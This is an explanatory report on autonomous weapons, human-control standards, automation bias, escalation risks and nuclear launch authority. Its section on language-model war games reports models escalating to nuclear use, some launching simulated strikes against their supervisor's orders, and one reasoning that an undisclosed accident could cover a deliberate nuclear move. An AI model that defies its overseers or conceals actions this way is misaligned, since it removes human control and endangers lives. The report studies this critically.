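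The military argument is that a side that waits for approval may lose to one that doesn't. Suppose two robotic guns spot each other at the same moment, and each has a 70 per cent chance of hitting with its first shot. One fires after a second, while the other waits five seconds longer for a human to approve the shot. The slower gun gets to shoot back only 30 per cent of the time. But many attacks aren't duels, and a drone approaching a supply truck from behind loses little by waiting five seconds.

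Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that jamming, which can cut the link between a weapon and its operator, is the strongest operational case for letting a weapon fire without human approval. The group adds that errors are also most dangerous under jamming, because nobody can call the weapon back.

*Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, describes American officials' argument that existing law already covers the problem. They say the law requires human judgment about distinction, proportionality and precaution, and that commanders, operators and designers remain accountable whatever the weapon does.

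This is correct but incomplete, because existing law doesn't specify how long a weapon may search or over how large an area. The doctrine of command responsibility also fits machines badly. It makes a commander guilty if he knew or should have known that his subordinates were committing crimes and failed to stop them. A machine can't commit a crime, so prosecutors would have to prove that the commander himself acted criminally, which is hard if he followed the manual.

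### Two standards applied to two weapons

Supporters of new rules mostly ask for "meaningful human control". They disagree about the details, but generally mean that people must understand the weapon, foresee roughly what it will do and be able to limit it. The Pentagon's directive instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise that judgment entirely before launch, whereas "control" suggests that someone can still intervene afterwards, or has at least set tight limits on the weapon beforehand.

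Consider a missile-defence battery guarding an air base, and a drone sent to destroy military trucks in a set area.

| Weapon and setting | Meaningful human control | Appropriate levels of human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Battery on automatic against ballistic missiles, airspace closed, crew watching | Allowed on most readings | Allowed |
| Same battery on automatic against aircraft, near an open airline route | Not allowed, because the crew couldn't check a target in time | Possible if officials judge the safeguards adequate |
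| Drone searching an evacuated strip for 20 minutes | Allowed on looser readings; stricter ones require a working radio link | Allowed |
| Same drone searching inhabited farmland for four hours | Not allowed | Possible; the phrase sets no limit on time or area |

The two drone missions could use identical software. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of military trucks and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian trucks for military ones. If it meets five of each in the evacuated strip, it will attack an average of 4.5 military trucks and 0.1 civilian ones. If it meets five military trucks and 200 civilian ones on the farmland, it will attack the same 4.5 military trucks on average, but 4 civilian ones. In this example, a commander's limits on time and area protect civilians more than halving the software's error rate would.

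American officials wouldn't necessarily approve the farmland mission. The Lieber Institute essay explains that the level of human judgment required varies with the setting, so a counter-drone defence under heavy threat may need less human input than a loitering munition in a city. But under the US phrase, the officials who want the weapon also decide what level is appropriate, and outsiders have little basis for challenging their decision. The essay warns that the standard could become "more formal than substantive" without stronger safeguards.

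"Meaningful" is vague as well. If it meant that a person must approve every shot, it would forbid the Phalanx gun's automatic mode, which few people on either side want to ban. The British and NATO wordings, which The Cove lists as "appropriate human oversight" and "appropriate levels of judgment and care", are no clearer. The Cove describes the various formulas as closely related, and points out that an Australian officer using an ally's targeting software may in practice be working to the ally's standard without anyone having decided that he should.

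### How people respond to a machine's advice

Requiring a human decision to fire protects people only if the human actually makes that decision. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, could make human approval a formality.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify aircraft as their own military's or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants judged ten partly or wholly obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in training, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

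People switched their answers 23 per cent of the time. With two possible answers and advice that was right half the time, the adviser would have contradicted them in only about half the rounds, so if they switched only when contradicted, they gave way in nearly half of those rounds. They also switched more in the harder rounds. Among people advised by an AI, those who knew least about AI switched in about 20 per cent of rounds, those with a little knowledge in 25 per cent, and those who knew most in 16 per cent. The researchers interpret this as a beginner's overconfidence in AI that fades with experience.

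Switching wasn't always an error, because half the advice was correct. For people who had done badly in practice, the study has a better measure, the share of AI-prompted switches that were improvements, counting only those that changed whether the answer was right. That share was only about half among those who knew least about AI, so the advice did them no good overall. It rose to nearly 70 per cent among those who knew most.

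The participants were civilians answering an online survey. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, which suggests that training may help. But they were volunteers in a classroom exercise that took about 12 minutes and put them in no danger.

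More worryingly, people made more errors of this kind when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, according to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite. A more accurate machine gives its supervisor less reason to stay alert, so the human check may be weakest on the rare occasions when the machine is wrong.

### Target lists in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to the report, the system marked as many as 37,000 people, about 10 per cent of them wrongly, and officers often spent around 20 seconds on each person, mainly checking that the target was male, before authorising a strike.

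The Israeli military denied this. In statements that The Cove quotes, it called Lavender "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and the figures "baseless in fact". Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders required before a strike. If so, the commanders set the low standard, and Lavender allowed them to apply it quickly.

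An army that wants to attack quickly will be tempted to shorten the human review of a long target list, or to approve names in bulk. By the reported figures, reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes each, it would take about 770 shifts.

Lavender wasn't an autonomous weapon, since by all accounts a human approved each strike. A rule that only required a human decision would have permitted everything in Abraham's report.

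The Cove suggests ways to make the check harder to skip. Staff would read out the system's confidence score and the source of its data before the commander decides, and a second officer would have to agree to the riskier strikes. A legal adviser would ask the commander what else they would want to know if they had ten more seconds. These steps seem more useful than the phrase "human in the loop", though tired staff could also come to follow them without thinking.

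### Five seconds

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the delay when a mission required it, as long as Congress was notified, and the rule wouldn't apply to defensive systems that must fire sooner. The group would also require companies to document an AI system's training data and known failures before winning a contract.

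The group argues that people need about three seconds to form even a basic picture of a situation, and that they gain little after seven. Part of its evidence is a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. A driver looking up from a phone has to see where the other cars are, which is simpler than working out whether a truck belongs to an enemy. The group also says that when a whole engagement lasts ten seconds or less, as in the Patriot accidents, the operator can't process and override a recommendation. If so, a guaranteed five seconds seems too short. The group itself calls five seconds a bare minimum, and the officers in Abraham's report had four times as long.

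The two exceptions would cover much of what the rule is meant to restrain. Phalanx and similar guns would be exempt as defences. A drone with a good radio link can usually wait five seconds for approval, so the rule would barely hinder it. A drone that has lost its link can't get approval, so its commander would need a waiver before launch. In practice, the proposal would mainly force commanders to tell Congress when they sent out weapons that nobody could supervise, which would be worthwhile but would do little to guarantee human judgment.

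### What the public thinks

For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people online between 28 January and 2 March 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses were studying satellite images for supply routes, recommending evacuation routes, controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications, identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and operating a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Participants also rated their agreement with several statements, including that machines should never decide about life and death without human control.

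| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Satellite images | Air-strike targets | Autonomous defence system | "Never without human control" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
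| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous system was the least popular use in all nine countries, including China, where support for military AI was relatively high overall. Yet its average rating fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in Britain. The same people strongly agreed that machines should never make such decisions alone. Perhaps the words "defence system" and "enemy units" made the killing less vivid than "life and death" did. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have been rated lower. Many people had no firm view, and about a third of the French sample didn't rate the autonomous system at all.

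Belief that AI benefits society best predicted support across the six uses, followed by hawkish views about military force. Moral opposition to autonomous killing made no clear difference to support for military AI in general, but it lowered support for the autonomous system.

The survey had no question about how people would feel if an enemy had such weapons. People who worried more about AI's dangers were slightly *more* supportive of military AI. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may want their country to keep up with rivals, though they couldn't test this. In an earlier American survey experiment by Horowitz, published in 2016, support for developing autonomous weapons rose significantly when people read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Public opposition may therefore be weakest when a government is most tempted to drop the human decision.

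### If the machine never made a mistake

If a weapon could always tell soldiers from civilians and always recognise surrender, the objection about distinction would disappear. So would most of the worry about prediction, although the commander still might not know which lawful target the weapon would attack or when. The surrendering soldiers in Sparrow's example would be safe, so his question about responsibility would arise mainly when people had given the weapon bad orders, and those people could be held responsible.

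Proportionality would remain a problem even with perfect sensors. They could show that an attack on a bridge would kill four civilians and delay an enemy brigade by six hours, but not whether the delay is worth four lives. A person has to decide that, either for each attack or by setting a general limit in advance. Whoever sets a general limit does so without knowing whom a particular attack would kill.

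On the other side, Arkin's argument would become very strong, because a human who could overrule a perfect machine might add mistakes. The argument from speed would remain because it doesn't depend on accuracy, and the jamming problem would remain too.

The dignity argument would still apply in full to a machine that made no errors. The English poet Robert Graves wrote in his memoir of the First World War that he once had a German soldier in his rifle sight while the man was taking a bath. The soldier was a lawful target, and a perfect machine would have fired. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the soldier.

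## How automated forces could escalate a crisis

A soldier who hesitates before firing, as Graves did, also slows a fight down. Critics of autonomous weapons fear that two automated forces, with no one to hesitate, could start a war before either government knew about it.

The feared sequence might run as follows when two navies, A and B, patrol a disputed reef with uncrewed boats. (The times are invented.)

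| Time | What happens | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | One of A's boats swerves towards one of B's to avoid a fishing net | Nobody |
| 4 s | B's boat classifies the turn as an attack and fires | Nobody |
| 10 s | The shots sink A's boat, and A's two nearest boats return fire | An operator on side A sees a link drop |
| 25 s | A missile battery on B's coast fires at the ship that launched A's boats | Operators on both sides |
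| 3 min | The missile hits the ship, which has 30 people on board | Both naval headquarters |
| 12 min | Defence ministers get their first phone call | Both governments |

B's boat misread the swerve, but everything else worked as designed. The two navies could not have tested how their rules would interact, because each keeps its software secret.

In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon produced a harmless example of automated escalation when both let software set their prices for the same book about flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and the book reached $23.7 million before anyone stepped in. A price starting at $100 would reach that level in 52 rounds.

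Return fire can grow in the same way. If one side's machines fire *a* shots for each shot they receive, and the other side's fire *b*, the exchange grows whenever *a* × *b* is greater than 1. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1.5, one shot at the first side leads to 2 in return, then 3, 6, 9, 18 and 27. If the first side cuts *a* to 0.5, the exchange dies out even if the other side changes nothing.

### The stock market comparison

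Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, calls this danger a "flash war". In *Army of None* (2018) he compares it with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices briefly collapsed.

US regulators traced the crash to a fund whose program began selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts without regard to price. Trading firms' programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The Dow Jones index was down about 9 per cent at its lowest point. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

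Rival armed forces have no such circuit breaker, because no authority can halt both sides the way an exchange can halt everyone who trades under its rules. Nor can anyone undo a missile strike the way the stock exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices that afternoon.

The comparison also exaggerates how fast a war at sea could escalate. Trading programs can act thousands of times a second, while a missile has to fly to its target and a boat runs out of ammunition. In the example above, three minutes pass before anyone dies, which is long enough for an officer to intervene, but only if he knows what is happening and has a way to stop it. Automated attacks on computer networks would resemble the market more closely.

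### Why fast weapons may reward the first strike

A crisis is stable when neither side gains by striking first. Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist, and Frank Sauer, a German political scientist, argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that autonomous weapons would undermine this stability. They imagined swarms watching each other at close range, with only seconds of warning before an attack. Whichever side fired first could destroy many of the other's weapons before they could be used, so both sides would program theirs to react very quickly. A glint of sunlight or a sudden turn could then start the fighting.

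The pressure to strike also affects governments that don't want a war. Suppose a government expects losses of 20 in a war it starts by surprise, but 100 in a war the enemy starts. If it waits, its expected loss is 100 multiplied by the chance that the enemy is about to attack. Once the government puts that chance above 20 per cent, striking looks better. The other government can make the same calculation, and each has to allow for the possibility that the other already has. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

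Defenders of uncrewed forces reply that such forces could make waiting safer. Cheap drones can be spread over hundreds of sites, so a surprise attack would destroy only some of them. If both sides had such forces, a government's loss, on a notional scale of harm, might be 50 if it struck first and 60 if it were struck first. It would then have to be 83 per cent sure of an attack before it gained by striking first. Lin-Greenberg's drone experiments also suggest that losing machines creates less pressure to retaliate than losing people.

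This is a good answer for forces that really are dispersed. But a thousand drones may depend on a few control stations and satellite links. An enemy who can disable those in one attack still has just as much reason to strike first, and the defender has just as much reason to fear it. The relief from having no crews at risk also ends once someone attacks a crewed ship or a control station, as in the clash at the reef.

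### RAND's wargame

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, used a wargame to explore how people might manage such forces. The game was set in a near future in which autonomous systems were common, and it involved the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea in a crisis in East Asia. Human players took part, using hypothetical autonomous systems.

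Wong and colleagues distinguished who makes the decisions from who is physically present. One side might keep people in charge of uncrewed ships, while the other lets software direct ships with crews aboard. The second arrangement looks more dangerous, because the software could start a fight in which people die immediately.

In a wargame described by Wong and colleagues, players signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to escalation that the players had not intended. Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially an opponent's attempts to calm things down. If so, a side that switches its machines to automatic to show resolve becomes less able to recognise a conciliatory reply.

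A single game can reveal a danger planners hadn't considered, but not how likely it is. Nobody replayed the crisis with slower machines to see whether it would have ended differently. The speed that caused the trouble was also partly an assumption, because the game's designers had to decide how machines that don't yet exist would behave.

### Language models as presidents and advisers

Researchers have since put real AI systems in charge of fictional countries. They use large language models, the software behind chatbots, because these models can read a description of a crisis and choose a response.

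The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera and colleagues. They simulated eight invented nations over 14 turns, with one model making every nation's decisions in each run. The options ranged from messages and trade agreements to invasion and nuclear attack. All five models they tested escalated to some degree, often unpredictably, even when the scenario began without a conflict. The most erratic was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Nuclear attacks were rare, however, and peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, as Fujimoto and Benz point out.

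In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national-security experts a fictional US–China crisis with no nuclear options, and had language models simulate teams facing the same choices. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on particular actions and were sometimes more aggressive. The models also simulated teams badly. For example, describing the imaginary players as strict pacifists made little difference to what the teams did.

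Later models don't clearly avoid the problem. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 newer models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Models designed to reason at greater length were no safer.

### What the 95 per cent figure means

The most widely reported simulation came from Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They had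 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a numerical value for scoring, but the models saw only the descriptions.

The paper reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games, and that 95 per cent of games "saw tactical nuclear use". Signalling could mean only announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration". Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games. King's College London's own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives 95 per cent for signalling, for threats and for use. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75 per cent.

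Payne's rates for each model probably explain the lower figure:

| Share of each model's games in which it reached this level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

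The three rates for tactical use average 76 per cent. A game with tactical use by only one side counts fully towards the 95 per cent but only half towards this average, so both figures can be correct.

Neither figure counts only nuclear explosions. Payne counted every action valued at 450 or more as tactical nuclear use. The action at 450 is a nuclear strike on a military target, but the options at 850 and 950 are only threats. A model that threatened cities without first launching a nuclear strike would therefore count as having used a nuclear weapon. Payne notes that strategic threats came before any nuclear use three times, so the share of games with a nuclear strike may be somewhat below 95 per cent.

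Strategic nuclear war happened three times in the simulations. Gemini chose it deliberately once, though Live Science reports that no model did. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that simulated accidents, after choosing actions rated 950 and 725 on the escalation scale. Under this rule, each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being raised by one to three steps, and only the side that suffered the accident knew about it.

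These accidents are the part of Payne's study that most resembles the clash at the reef. They occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and opponents couldn't tell them from deliberate attacks. A model could disclose an accident in a public statement, but some saw an advantage in not disclosing it. In one game, Claude reasoned that an accident its opponent didn't know about might "provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear move.

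The scoring encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Until someone had used a nuclear weapon, threats against cities earned no more than a lesser nuclear threat. Conceding widened the gap, which may help explain why no model ever chose any of the eight options for giving ground. In one scenario, the players were told that success required "decisive nuclear action".

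Deadlines also seemed to increase escalation. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the two effects.

### One model, three results

Two studies from August 2026 show how much a test's design affects its result. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put multiple-choice questions to eight models. In its 76 escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five actions to a real nuclear-armed state, from no escalation to nuclear use, and there was no game to win. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), by contrast, a model chose the last move of a game for the only side with nuclear weapons, after reading that its leaders expected it to win and that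 launching would win immediately.

Both studies included GPT-5.2, as Payne's did.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend an action, with no score | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Win territory from a nuclear-armed rival | Reached 450 or more in 64% of games |
| Touchent | Make a final move in which launching always wins | 93–100% of runs |

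The percentages don't measure quite the same thing, since a model has many chances to use a weapon in a game but only one when answering a question. But they vary too widely for any one of them to represent GPT-5.2's general willingness to use nuclear weapons.

Small changes to a prompt can matter as much as the rules. Touchent found that when Claude Sonnet 4.6's side was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese prompt. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the rate for the English prompt from 40 to 93 per cent.

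The models can give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and the models gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others. They recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model, and nuclear use much less often. They were about three times as likely to choose a nuclear option for North Korea as for the United States, although some of that difference may reflect the two countries' actual policies.

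No army is known to have given a language model authority to fire, and Payne writes that nobody proposes letting one make nuclear decisions. A patrol boat's software doesn't take its government's reputation into account, so these studies have little bearing on the three-minute clash at the reef. They are more relevant to language models that advise commanders. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites press reports that American forces used Claude during operations in Iran to assess intelligence, plan strikes and game out battlefield situations. A commander who asks such a system only once whether to escalate won't know whether it would have given a different answer a minute later.

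### Brakes on automatic return fire

Separation zones would keep rival machines far enough apart that a sudden turn wouldn't look like an attack. Two boats heading towards each other at 20 metres a second each would close a gap of 2 kilometres in 50 seconds, but a gap of 20 kilometres would take them more than eight minutes. A zone does less against missiles, since one flying at 300 metres a second covers 20 kilometres in just over a minute. The bigger difficulty is political, because rival navies patrol a disputed reef to assert their claims to it, and neither will readily accept a line that keeps its boats away. Even the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required American and Soviet ships to stay clear of one another, set no minimum distance.

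Limits on return fire look more promising, because a state can adopt them on its own. A useful rule would let machines shoot automatically at an incoming missile but require an officer's approval before they shoot at the boat or battery that fired it. If A had followed this rule, the clash at the reef could have ended after ten seconds with the loss of one uncrewed boat. In the earlier arithmetic, the rule sets *a* to zero, which stops the exchange whatever the value of *b*.

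The drawback is that B's boat survives and may fire again. A navy could reduce this risk by letting its machines fire a fixed number of shots at an attacker before they have to wait for an officer. An enemy who knew the number of shots, or the length of the wait, could plan an attack around it, so a navy has a reason to keep these details secret. But it also has a reason to publish them, because a rival has less to fear from an accident if it knows that the boats won't respond to a stray shot with a barrage.

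Recall functions help only after someone has decided to use them. At the reef, ministers could have called back the surviving boats after 12 minutes, but the missile had hit nine minutes earlier. Militaries also worry that an enemy might copy the recall signal and send their whole force home. A timer avoids that problem. Each boat's permission to fire could run out after an hour unless an officer renewed it, so a boat that lost its link would eventually stop firing. But an enemy could then disarm the boats by jamming the renewals, and the timer would not prevent the first exchange of fire.

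Hotlines between militaries are also too slow for the first exchange, but they might prevent the next one if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the American defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart. The proposed US–China hotline for AI incidents could also go unanswered. A caller who blames a malfunction also needs evidence, and the most convincing evidence is an action the other side can see, such as turning the remaining boats around.

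Limits that depend on an international agreement have poor prospects for now. Hiebert expects dire accidents and miscalculations if states field autonomous weapons without shared limits, but notes that China, Israel, Russia and the United States all refused to sign the latest joint declaration on military AI. A state can set its own limits without an agreement, but commanders may lift them when they expect an attack. Players in the RAND game changed their machines' level of autonomy to show resolve during the crisis. If a captain can do the same at sea, the limits may already have been lifted when a boat swerves to avoid a net.

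## Nuclear launch authority and automated retaliation

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, whereas a naval captain in a crisis may be able to change how much autonomy his boats have. But a president facing a missile attack would have only minutes to decide, and some strategists have concluded that a machine should retaliate if the president can't.

### From the satellite to the silo

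Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network through which leaders learn of an attack and send orders to nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service reports that, by some estimates, the American network consists of about 250 separate systems. Its most demanding task is to let a president fire land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them in their silos. Strategists call this "launch on warning", but American officials prefer "launch under attack". Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, find the official term misleading because the American missiles would leave before any enemy warhead exploded.

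Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, describes the sequence:

1. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the missiles' engines almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to the North American air-defence command (NORAD), to Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, and to a command centre in the Pentagon.
2. Warning teams report how confident they are that the attack is real. Ground radars can pick up long-range missiles about ten minutes after launch.
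3. Officers bring more and more senior people into a conference until they reach the president. In a massive surprise attack they would probably call him immediately.
4. The president hears his options. A military aide always carries a briefcase, the "football", with a list of attack plans that a former aide compared to a breakfast menu. The president can also wait.
5. To give an order, he proves who he is with a code from a card called the "biscuit". The Pentagon centre turns the order into a coded message of about 150 characters.
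6. Launch crews check the message against codes in their safes. Five two-person crews control each group of 50 land-based missiles, and any two crews can launch them, so six of the ten officers could refuse without stopping the launch.

| Minutes after a Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| Almost at once | Satellites detect the missiles |
| A few | Warning teams give a first assessment, and officers may call the president |
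| About 10 | Ground radars can confirm the attack |
| 27 | Last moment for the president's order |
| 28 | Crews receive the order |
| 30 | American land-based missiles leave as Russian warheads arrive |

The last three rows count back from a 30-minute flight, allowing one minute to send the order and two to fire. By this count, 17 minutes remain between radar confirmation and the last possible order. Published estimates of the president's time to decide are much lower. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put it at under ten minutes, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative puts it at two or three at best. The subtraction leaves out the time needed to rule out a false alarm, reach the president, brief him and get the missiles safely away. Missiles from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in 15 minutes, so the last possible order would come at minute 12.

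U.S. submarine missiles take longer to fire than land-based ones, about 15 minutes according to Knight-Boyle and 12 according to Lewis in *Reframing the Nuclear De-Alerting Debate*. The delay matters less for submarines because an attacker can't easily find them. Nobody can recall either kind of missile after launch.

Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who became a researcher at Princeton, doubted that a president would decide much in the time available. Blair (2007) called much of the process "quasi-automatic" and described it as "going to war by checklist". Elsewhere, Blair compared a president facing an apparent attack to a conductor on a runaway train.

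### Why one person decides

Sole presidential authority began as a way to prevent nuclear attacks. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US Army's chief of staff wrote that nobody was to drop a third bomb on Japan without the president's express permission. In 1948 President Truman said he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to use an atomic bomb, and the National Security Council made the president's control formal policy that September. Knight-Boyle writes that the main argument for sole authority today is that it allows a quick launch.

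Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the president's launch order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead more often to discussion and a changed order than to a refusal. Only the senior officers who receive the order could judge its legality, because missile crews aren't told the reason for it.

The legal check is also weaker in wartime. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle that a strike killing 7 million Russian civilians could be proportionate if it would demonstrably save 170 million American ones. He worried more about a president who acts erratically during a war than about one who tries to start a nuclear war for no reason.

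Officials have sometimes tried to check the president's launch authority. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to come to him or the secretary of state if Nixon gave a launch order. The officers had no legal duty to follow Schlesinger's instruction. Bills now before Congress would limit a president's power to use nuclear weapons first. Even people who want such limits mostly accept that a president under nuclear attack would have no time to consult Congress.

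### Orders given in advance

President Eisenhower predelegated some authority to use nuclear weapons in the 1950s, when early warning barely existed and orders might not have reached the forces in time. In April 1956 he allowed air-defence units to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. In 1959 he approved instructions that let certain senior commanders respond to a major attack with nuclear weapons if they couldn't reach the president in time.

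President Kennedy left these instructions in place, although his adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him in 1961 that a commander facing a large Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative.

From 1957 to 1968, standing orders code-named Furtherance called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. China had no nuclear weapons until 1964, so the United States might have destroyed the country over an attack it had no part in. In October 1968, all the advisers at a meeting with President Johnson urged him to change the orders, and he did. Under the new orders, commanders were to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only.

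Later presidents withdrew the remaining predelegated authority, and NORAD's commander apparently lost the last of it in 1992. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning and communications had also made predelegation less necessary.

Britain still gives a kind of advance order. Each new prime minister writes a letter to the commander of every missile submarine, who is to open it only if an attack has destroyed the government. A human decides what the letter says, though perhaps years before the attack and without knowing who the attacker will be.

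### What Perimeter does

The Soviet Union put a system called Perimeter, known in the West as Dead Hand, into service in 1985 so that it could retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders. The American journalist David Hoffman described it in *The Dead Hand* (2009). One of his sources was Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on it. By their account:

1. The leadership switches the system on in a crisis.
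2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checks whether its links to the military leadership still work.
4. If there have been explosions and the links are dead, launch authority passes to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. The officers can fire command rockets, which fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

In this version, the machine transfers launch authority, and people decide whether to use it. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) also describes a system that hands authority to a lower-level official. But some former Soviet officials told American interviewers in the 1990s about a version in which sensors alone would set off the command rockets. Accounts conflict over whether the military ever accepted that version.

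Russia's missile-force commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. Russia has published too little to show whether officers are still in the bunker after any upgrades. If they are, they would have to decide whether to launch based on dead phone lines and a machine's report that nuclear weapons had hit their country, and they might feel they had little choice.

### The case for an American dead hand

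In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), the American nuclear strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed a system based on artificial intelligence that would detect an attack and direct the nuclear forces according to decisions made in advance. They argued that faster and stealthier Russian and Chinese missiles would cut warning time until the president could no longer decide and give an order before the warheads landed. An enemy that believed this might be tempted to kill the American leadership in the hope that nobody would be left to retaliate.

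There is a serious case for automating retaliation. A president would still choose the response, but could do so in advance, over weeks with lawyers and generals, instead of in three minutes with warheads on the way. Automation would also commit the country to retaliating, in Schelling's sense, by removing the risk that a surviving official would hesitate after an enemy had destroyed Washington.

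Yarynich also argued that such a system can calm the leaders who have it. If they know that retaliation will follow even if they die, they can risk waiting when an alarm is unclear. The Soviet Union never announced Perimeter during the Cold War, so the system did little to frighten the Americans, but it could still have reassured Soviet leaders.

There is some evidence that automation makes nuclear threats more effective. Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO intervenes. Some participants read that an automated system would carry out the threat, and the others read that people would. Members of the public were about 13 percentage points more likely to believe the automated threat. The politicians were nine points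 more willing to back down, although on average they didn't find the automated threat more believable.

The survey tested a threat to use nuclear weapons first. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack is already much easier to believe, so automation can add less to its credibility.

### Submarines and the chain of command

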